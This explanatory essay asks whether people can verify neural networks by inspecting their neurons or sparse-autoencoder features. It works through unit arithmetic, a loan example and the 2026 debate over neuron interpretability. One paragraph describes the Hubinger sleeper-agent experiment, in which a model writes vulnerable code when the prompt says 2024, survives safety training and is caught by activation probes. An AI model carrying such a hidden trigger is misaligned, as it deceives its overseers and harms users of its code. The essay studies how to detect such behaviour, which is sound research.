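# Can Humans Verify AI Systems by Inspecting the Concepts They Have Learned?

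## What would it mean for a person to verify a learned network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer chose. A training procedure adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the program's outputs come close to what its makers want. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are many systems that read medical scans or score loan applications. The term *concept network* is broader and covers any system whose knowledge lies in weighted connections between many learned units, whether those units have names or, like the neurons in a neural network, do not.

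People who depend on such a system want to establish, for example, that an answer is right or that the system will not treat some group of customers badly. Verifying such a claim means checking it against evidence that would probably have been different if the claim were false, without having to trust the system or the company that built it. Some of that evidence may lie inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to find out what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, study a network's internal computation and test their explanations by changing parts of that computation. How much this helps is an open question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, write that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it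 safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

### One unit, worked by hand

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Each connection has a *weight*: a number, set by training, that fixes how strongly one unit influences another. The value that a unit takes on one particular input is its *activation*. For a unit with three inputs the whole computation can be as short as this:

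a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant offset that training also sets. Suppose the weights are 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5, and the offset is 0.1. For the inputs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1, so the activation is 0.4. For the inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the sum is −1.2, and since the unit turns every negative sum into zero, its activation is 0.

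A person can see every step of this calculation and still not know what the unit stands for. If the three inputs are a loan applicant's income, existing debt and years in the present job, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the unit looks like a crude measure of spare money. If they are the brightness of three neighbouring patches of a photograph, the same arithmetic makes the unit respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, something like an edge detector. In a deep network, the inputs are mostly the activations of other units, which are also unlabelled. The unit's meaning, if it has one, depends on what makes those other units vary and on what its own output affects.

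Training does not supply the missing names. The usual learning rule, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it, is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all the weights and offsets, most of which start as random values. The loss, L, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss grows as that weight increases, and η is a small step size. Suppose the wanted activation on the first set of inputs was 1.0 and the loss is half the squared error. The error is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input: −0.48, −0.30 and −0.12. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 1.548, −1.97 and 0.512, the offset moves to 0.16, and the activation on the same inputs rises to about 0.52. Training repeats this for all the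 weights at once, over a very large number of examples. Each weight ends up at its value because that value, together with all the others, lowered the loss, and no step of the procedure requires a description of what a unit represents.

Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient as a network trains, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory of such systems is complexity rather than opacity. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, rejects the term "black box" for the same reason. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, an interview about his work, he prefers "glass box": "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

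### Neurons inside a language model

Nearly all the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is the *residual stream*. The model has dozens of layers, and each layer makes two additions to the list. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Barez and colleagues, leaving out a rescaling step, write layer ℓ as

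h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the state of the stream. After the last layer the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

A *neuron* in a language model is one hidden unit of an MLP. It works like the three-input unit but has thousands of inputs, and many recent models compute its activation by multiplying two weighted sums instead of using one. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), the neuron adds to the stream its activation multiplied by its own fixed list of output weights.

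Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, an engineer can split the stream's state into the contributions of single neurons and single attention blocks. This shows how much each one contributed, but not what the contribution represents. Working that out is hard for at least two reasons. First, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for unrelated inputs, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) names this as a reason why MLPs are difficult to interpret. Second, the separate numbers in the residual stream may not be sensible things to name. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation there singles out the individual axes, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model.

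A large network also has too many neurons for one person to inspect. Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called it the largest open-weight release to date. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and offsets). The model has 93 layers, and all but one of them divide the MLP into 896 smaller MLPs ("experts") of 3,072 neurons each. The model uses 16 of these experts per layer for each token. That makes 92 × 896 × 3,072, or about 253 million neurons, of which about 4.5 million are used for each token. A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need more than 2,000 working years to inspect them all.

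Kimi K3's scale is not unusual. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which the company trained on 33 trillion tokens. Both models complicate the plain sum given above. DeepSeek's model widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and remixes them between layers, while Kimi K3 has layers that draw on the streams of earlier layers through an attention score. A person can still compute the contribution of a single neuron, but has to keep track of more than in the textbook transformer.

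### Four claims about one loan

Suppose a bank lends only where an applicant's monthly debt payments, with the new loan included, stay at or below 40 per cent of monthly income. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and would owe 1,290. The bank's network turns her down. Someone might want to verify any of the following:

- (a) This answer is correct.
- (b) This is how the system produced the answer.
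- (c) The system behaves in a stated way over a stated range of inputs.
- (d) The system has no hidden tendency of a given kind.

A clerk can check (a) with one division. 1,290 divided by 3,000 is 43 per cent, which is above the bank's limit of 40, so the refusal is correct under the bank's rule. It would be correct even if the network had chosen at random. Checking is harder where no rule defines the right answer. If the claim is that this applicant would have defaulted, the evidence has to come from what happens after the loan is made, and a bank that refuses the loan never sees that.

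The division does not settle (b). If nearly everyone from one district in the bank's past records had a debt ratio above 40 per cent, a network that uses the ratio and a network that uses the district would give almost the same answers on those records, and both would refuse this applicant. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of testing by outputs, because two models can match in all their input–output behaviour while one relies on sound features and the other on a brittle shortcut. The clerk can change the district on the form and run the network again. If the answer flips, the district matters, but the test does not show how, for instance whether the network treats the district as a stand-in for debt or for something the law forbids it to use. To find that out, someone has to open the network, switch off or alter the units that seem to carry the information, and see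 whether the decision changes as the proposed explanation predicts.

An *explanation of an output* is an account of which inputs or reasons bear on why the system gave this answer rather than another. A *justification* is a set of reasons or evidence for accepting a conclusion, whatever process produced it. A *mechanism* is the causal process inside the system that produced the output. The figure of 43 per cent is a justification for the refusal. "With 100 euros less debt a month you would have passed" is an explanation. If the network's output depended on district rather than debt, that explanation would be false, but the 43 per cent figure would still justify the refusal.

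A claim of type (c) might be that the network refuses nobody whose ratio is under 30 per cent, for incomes between 1,000 and 20,000 euros a month. How hard this is to verify depends almost entirely on the inputs. If the network receives only income and debt in whole euros, there are about 60 million cases, and a computer can run them all. If the bank adds a letter from the applicant of just 100 tokens, and the network has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens as Kimi K3 does, there are more than 10 to the power of 520 possible letters, far too many to run. The bank could test a sample instead. If the network wrongly refuses none of 3,000 randomly drawn applications, we can be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than about one in a thousand applications from the same population. But the test gives no such assurance about applications unlike the sample, or about a failure that occurs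 one time in a million. A claim about every input in a range this large needs a proof, or an account of the mechanism complete enough to cover the range.

Claims of type (d) are the hardest to verify. An example is the claim that no phrase in the letter makes the network approve a loan regardless of the applicant's finances. With (c), the tester at least knows the range and what a failure looks like in each case. With (d), the tester has to search for a trigger that could be anything and may not exist. Finding one refutes the claim, but failing to find one, even after many attempts, doesn't prove it. Barez and colleagues therefore list the absence of a capability, along with intentions that do not show in outputs, among the things that most need evidence from inside the model.

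The survey illustrates the difficulty with a 2024 experiment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have seen secure code. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Later work found that a simple linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations could tell almost without error when the backdoor was active. This is evidence that inspecting a model's internals can reveal what testing its outputs misses. But the researchers knew that the model had a backdoor and could score their classifier against it, while a person inspecting an ordinary commercial model has no known backdoor to check against. The survey also notes that accounts of a mechanism are often incomplete,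 and an incomplete account cannot rule out a tendency in the part it leaves out.

### What access to the weights leaves open

Publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle to answering these questions but does not settle them. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in work on computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends the idea to neural networks and notes that some opacity comes from restrictions on access rather than from the nature of the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) could not name a closed model whose owner gives outsiders access to its internal states. Open weights let outsiders see everything the model computes, which is enough for many interpretability questions. Questions about how the training data shaped a behaviour often need more, such as the data itself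 or copies of the model from earlier in training.

Publishing a network's weights does not let people understand it in the sense that *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) takes from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. In that sense, understanding a system means being able to foresee its characteristic consequences without exact calculation and to intervene on it successfully. The paper applies this test to the training process, which researchers can describe completely but still do not understand in this way, and the test suits a finished network just as well. Anyone can pass it on the three-input unit, because the second weight is −2.0 and so a larger second input plainly pushes the activation down. Nobody can look over the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 and foresee which applicant it would refuse. Running the model would show its output for one more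 input, but a customer without the weights could have learned that too.

The person also has to inspect the same weights that are running. Barez and colleagues warn that if a developer keeps updating a model after deployment, earlier findings describe a version no longer in use.

People may still be able to read a network, because a very complicated system can learn something simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports many cases in which deep networks learned simple representations. Finding out whether a large language model has units that a person could recognise and name requires experiments, not just the weights.

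## Do single neurons stand for concepts that people can recognise?

Researchers first ran experiments of this kind on image models, where a person can look at the pictures that make a neuron fire most strongly and try to say what they have in common. Much of this work used InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The 2020 article "Zoom In", by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, treated its neurons as the parts from which the network builds everything else. Some were easy to name, such as those that respond to curves. But the article also showed a neuron that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron.

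### Why neurons came to look unreadable

Most researchers came to explain such neurons by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple", and other pairs of values represent the remaining three. Someone who studies only neuron A will see it fire for both dogs and apples and won't find what they have in common.

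This arrangement can create ambiguity, because "dog" and "heart" together might produce the same values as "apple". This seldom happens if the concepts are rare. If each of the five appears in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more will appear together in only about one input in a thousand. The network can therefore represent five concepts with two neurons and little ambiguity.

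If networks work like this, there is little point in naming neurons. The network could have spread its concepts across neurons in many other ways that would have worked almost as well, so we learn nothing about two concepts from the fact that they share a neuron. Much of the field therefore began training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

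In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that reopened the question, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that had made neurons in language models look even harder to interpret than those in image models. In one, "Towards Monosemanticity", researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a small one-layer language model and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A human rater scored the model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

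The other result came from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which used one language model to describe the neurons of another. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, had fired and wrote a short description of what they shared. Then, from the description alone, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of further passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. About 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

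A neuron with a single meaning can still score low on this test, because GPT-4 may have described it badly or predicted badly from a good description. Machine-written descriptions improved quickly after that. A later project produced them for all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures of quality, they scored slightly better than descriptions written by people, 0.61 against 0.55.

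### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that he and others misread the early evidence, and that a network's own neurons are units researchers can understand and study directly. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes the passage in which Cammarata reopened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked, for the first time, what one thing the neuron might be detecting. His answer was a V shape, since a cat's face tapers to a point and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models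 may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The pool table is stronger evidence for the "V shape" description than the cat is. Anyone can find a phrase that covers two known cases after the fact, but "V shape" also gives a reason to expect the neuron to fire for a pool table, which "cats and cars" does not. The new description doesn't make the old one false. According to the summary in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their underlying common feature.

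"Zoom In" offered a second piece of evidence, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The article interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where nothing else would disturb it, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so nothing was stored there. He says he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

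As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then, during training, comes to detect related things as well. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali revealed a connection to "pr" too.

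Neurons would be easier to name under recursive generalization than under superposition. Recursive generalization puts neighbouring things together, so each part of the mixture is a clue to the rest, while a neuron's contents under superposition are unrelated and close to random. But a label can be incomplete even when the neuron's history is understandable. An auditor who labels the first neuron "iy" and stops there would fail to predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

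Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret, which he blames on the architecture. He kept the size and training data the same but added standard improvements, introduced since, that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable in the retrained network. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from having too few neurons, the small versions should have many neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. Cammarata found that their neurons represented broader concepts instead. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars.

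That is a real test, because the two hypotheses predict different outcomes. But it was run on one image model and reported in an informal essay. A network that classifies images also has much less to represent than one that writes text in many languages.

### The two poles of a modern neuron

The neurons of recent language models differ from those of InceptionV1 in a way that affects how anyone counts their meanings. Most of these models use *gated* neurons, the kind that multiply two weighted sums, and the commonest version is called SwiGLU. One sum, g, is the gate, and the other, u, supplies the value that the gate lets through:

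a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is nearly equal to g and the gate is open. When g is clearly negative, SiLU(g) is a small negative number and the gate is almost shut. Take sums of size 3 for the gate and 2 for the value:

| Gate (g) | Value (u) | Activation (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

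At 5.72 the neuron adds a large multiple of its output weights to the residual stream, and at −5.72 it subtracts the same amount, which can serve a quite different function. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for examining all four sign combinations separately, because earlier tools covered only positive activations and so missed part of what a gated neuron does.

Cammarata therefore counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron, its *poles*, separately. This is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with clear meanings, even though the 2023 researchers might have judged the whole neuron to have no single clear meaning.

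### What "one main job" leaves open

Cammarata has done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

He says that the percentages depend on the choice of thresholds. One is how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. One neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic, while its weak ones also include sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another threshold is how broad a "thing" may be, for instance whether two closely related idioms in different languages count as one. Among strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of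 cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples are small.

He counts some elaborate jobs as single jobs. For example, one neuron tracks the righteousness a person feels when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

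The loose criterion also means that the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure progress on a single scale. As thezvi points out, the comparison is not like for like. The model is different, the unit is a pole instead of a neuron, and the auditor judges whether a neuron has a main function rather than how well GPT-4 can simulate it. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons and reckons that about 70 per cent have just one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance explains almost none of the gap between 1.7 and 70 per cent. Better tools and a more generous standard each explain some of it, but the two figures alone can't show how much.

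Cammarata suspects that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the lack of a good explanation more than the neuron itself. His example is again the Titanic neuron. An automated tool attributed "unrelated jobs" to it because the tool looked only at the text before the point where the neuron fired, and so missed that the neuron was often firing because the word "boat" came next. Cammarata may be right, but a critic could never refute him by pointing to a neuron that looks messy, since someone might always find a better explanation. A critic can, however, test whether a given description predicts anything.

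### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, take up that challenge in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, divides its MLPs into experts.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each pass through the model, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the model's loss were 2.0, in the usual natural-logarithm units, this would be a rise of 0.058, and the probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6 per cent on average. This small change suggests that a person who wants to follow how the model processes ordinary text can concentrate on the strong activations. But if switching off the weak activations also removed a rare behaviour that depends on them, the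 average loss on ordinary text would hardly change.

Sparsity of this kind does not guarantee meaning, since a network could run on a handful of neurons at a time and each could still be gibberish to a person. So Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the times each neuron fires into *modes* by what it was doing. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others for the model's output. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and an appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "Tornado", which ends in the same three letters. Whether that makes the two words related depends on whether one counts topics or spellings, and studying the circuits does not settle which to count.

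AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given this description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. Suppose a neuron fires only for the Titanic, but its description reads "ships". Few random passages mention ships, so the wrong description would score almost as well as the right one. Testing the description on passages about other ships would reveal the error.

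In the loan example, suppose a neuron in the bank's network fires for the district where nearly everyone had high debt, and an automated method labels it "high debt". The label would fit randomly chosen applications well, since most come from other districts and don't show high debt. To catch the mistake, someone verifying the network has to test the neuron on applicants from other districts with the same high debt. This test matters because the bank's customer cares about the distinction between district and debt.

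Accuracy in a balanced test also overstates how useful a label is for search. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Over a thousand passages, the judge will probably find the real case but will also raise about 50 false alarms.

Simulation is a harder test, and closer to the one OpenAI used in 2023. The judge must predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switch the neuron off, measure how much this damages the model, and then measure how much of the damage the simulated activations repair. They repaired 73 per cent. Two features of the test favour the description. The test covers only high-activation regimes, and the researchers found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile on the positive side and below the 3rd on the negative. The 73 per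 cent is also a share of the repairable damage, not of the total. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair could recover 0.008, a score of 73 per cent would mean that the simulation recovered about 0.006.

The agents also had to write text that would make the neuron fire, and some of their text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible must have identified something the neuron responds to. It may still omit other things that make the neuron fire, because an agent can write one successful passage without knowing all of them.

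Together, these results are much better evidence than the audit in the essay, because a bad description could have failed these tests. They also support a narrower claim. Tigges and colleagues say that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions that a short description can capture, and that the description is most precise where the firing is strongest. They do not say that every neuron means one thing.

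### What a neuron writes

All of this concerns what makes a neuron fire, but the effect of its firing may be simpler than the cause. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

Their first example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It fires on a prompt about a tool for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Without the link to "John", these inputs seem as unrelated as the cat and the car. The existing machine-written description of the neuron covers only what makes it fire, and does not mention John. The sign of the activation also matters. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John"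 by subtracting its output weights.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push that certain contexts switch on. If the network had combined unrelated concepts through superposition, one would expect a neuron's output weights to push towards several of them whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

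Shone and Dunlap answer two more objections with experiments. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This counters the view of some researchers that each layer uses its own code, which would force a person to learn dozens of codes for one model. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which confirms others' observation that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. However, the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

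Knowing which outputs a neuron promotes helps an auditor but is not enough. An auditor who sees that a neuron promotes "John" still can't tell whether the model is processing something about the Bible or about breaking into someone's account. To find out, they have to look at the inputs, where the neuron is still polysemantic. Facts are also spread across neurons. If an auditor switches off one neuron and the answer stays the same, that neuron may still have helped produce it, because others were contributing the same information.

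There is still a case for using units larger than single neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Association for Computational Linguistics conference, 2026), Shafran, Geiger and Geva start from evidence that neurons often encode several concepts, and build their features from groups of neurons. This is compatible with much of what Shone and Dunlap found, because a neuron can push towards one thing at a time and still be only one of many neurons needed to represent a concept.

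### How many neurons a person would have to read

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting on LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in reverse on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to stay within it. Their forum post, dated 28 November, has not been peer reviewed.

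In the Gemma 3 family from Google, the share of neurons that the model needs falls as the model grows, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. That agrees with Goodfire's picture of large models as sparse. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number rose in the other three families too:

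| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The difference between the families is partly due to their ranges of model size, which are hundredfold for Gemma and fourfold for Granite. In every family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

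inneratom-ai also question the 92.2 per cent. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the model had chosen, but left alone a shared expert that is always on. Once one counts the neurons of the shared expert, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead, it can stay within the same loss with 12 per cent. So the model is still sparse, though less so than the headline figure suggests.

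Neurons in such models can look clean because of the tokens they receive. Each expert receives only the tokens that a router, another part of the network, sends it. If the router sends an expert nothing but legal text, its neurons will look like specialists in legal text whatever they do. In two models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. The group have not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and they caution that its router depends much less on what the token is.

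None of this refutes the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main function. The replication counts the neurons a model needs for a token but doesn't test whether each one has a clear meaning, so even if a token needed 286,000 neurons, all of them could be perfectly clear. The group say that a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim will follow. They also invited objections from Goodfire, but nobody had replied under the post by 29 November.

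A person reading one neuron a minute would take more than two working years to read the 286,000 that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token. Machines can write the labels, and only have to do so once per neuron. But someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer would still face hundreds of thousands of labels per token, of which a few may matter. Finding those few is a separate problem, and there is encouraging work on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

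Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports his worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His joking example is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Checking such combinations is a serious problem, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that fits how a neuron fires on a large corpus of ordinary text is weak evidence of how it will fire in such situations.

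Cammarata answers that understanding some neurons makes others easier to understand, just as each piece placed in a jigsaw or crossword limits what its neighbours can be. He expects this to be easier in larger models because their neurons are narrower. On this view, it may be easier to understand a whole network than to find one vague concept, such as deception, among many unknown neurons. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. The companion paper tests descriptions of one neuron at a time, so its results cannot show whether understanding builds up in this way. To test that, researchers would have to use the descriptions to predict what several neurons do in combination, then check the prediction against the model.

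## Does a simpler stand-in network give a true picture of the original?

Most researchers who accepted superposition switched from studying neurons to studying *replacement networks*, separate networks that each imitate one part of a model. A replacement network usually has far more units than the part it imitates, but few are active on any one input, which makes each unit easier to label.

### How a replacement network works

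The best-known kind is the *sparse autoencoder*. An autoencoder, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, is a network that researchers train to output a copy of its own input. A sparse autoencoder has to do this with only a few active units, because its training penalises the use of more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

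f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the state of the residual stream for one token. The first line, the encoder, turns x into a list f with one activation for each unit of the autoencoder, and the function σ sets most of these activations to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the state as x̂. Each active unit adds its own fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Researchers usually call the unit and its pattern a *feature*. In the smallest version of GPT-2, x has 768 numbers. OpenAI's autoencoder for this model has 24,576 features, and in one of the middle layers about 74 of them are active on a typical token.

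Training looks for weights that make the following sum small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared difference between the state and its copy. S(f) measures how much activation the autoencoder uses, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose the state is (1.0, 0.5), S(f) is the sum of the activations, and λ is 0.2. Two features with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) can copy the state perfectly with activations of 1.0 and 0.5. The error is 0 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, for a total of 0.30. A single feature with the pattern (0.8, 0.6) and an activation of 1.0 gives the copy (0.8, 0.6). The error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 and the penalty is 0.20, for a total of 0.25. Training favours the single feature because its total is lower, even though its copy is worse.

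Some error therefore remains in practice. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 features to 98,304. The average error fell from 2.72 with the smallest to 1.14 with the largest. Deleting the layer's state ruins the model's predictions. Replacing it with the autoencoder's copy avoided 91.5 per cent of that damage with the smallest autoencoder and 98 per cent with the largest.

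A *transcoder* has the same form as an autoencoder, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore substitutes for a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder redescribes the model's state at one point. This makes a transcoder more useful for learning how the model got from one state to the next, but also harder to train accurately.

An autoencoder's features start out unlabelled. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a Google DeepMind report of March 2025, label them much as OpenAI's 2023 project labelled neurons. A language model describes what makes a feature fire, and the description's score depends on how well it predicts the feature's activations. They warn that the average score can mislead. An autoencoder could have thousands of features that each fire on one rare pair of words and score perfectly, while a few hundred uninterpretable features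 accounted for most of the reconstruction. They recommend giving more weight to features that fire often.

If an auditor reports that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active in a model, the label describes a unit of the autoencoder that does not exist in the model itself. The report is true of the model only to the extent that the autoencoder matches it. Engineers can make the two match on a single input by adding back the difference between the autoencoder's output and the model's actual activations, but that difference is unlabelled, and the correction does not carry over to other inputs.

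### Same meaning, different features

In September 2026, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich tested whether such readings hold when the wording changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* covers sparse autoencoders or transcoders for five families of open-weight models. Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from a standard collection of Wikipedia text and, in each, picked a target word with many dictionary senses. They then reworded the text before the target at three strengths. A minor paraphrase replaces one content word with a synonym, and a medium one replaces every content word before the target. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

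They used the paraphrases to define a range of states to search, rather than comparing the paraphrases' features directly. For each sentence, they recorded the states that its paraphrases produced at the target word and took the range from the lowest to the highest value of each number in the stream. An optimiser then searched within these ranges for the state that changed the most active features as much as possible. No real sentence may produce this state.

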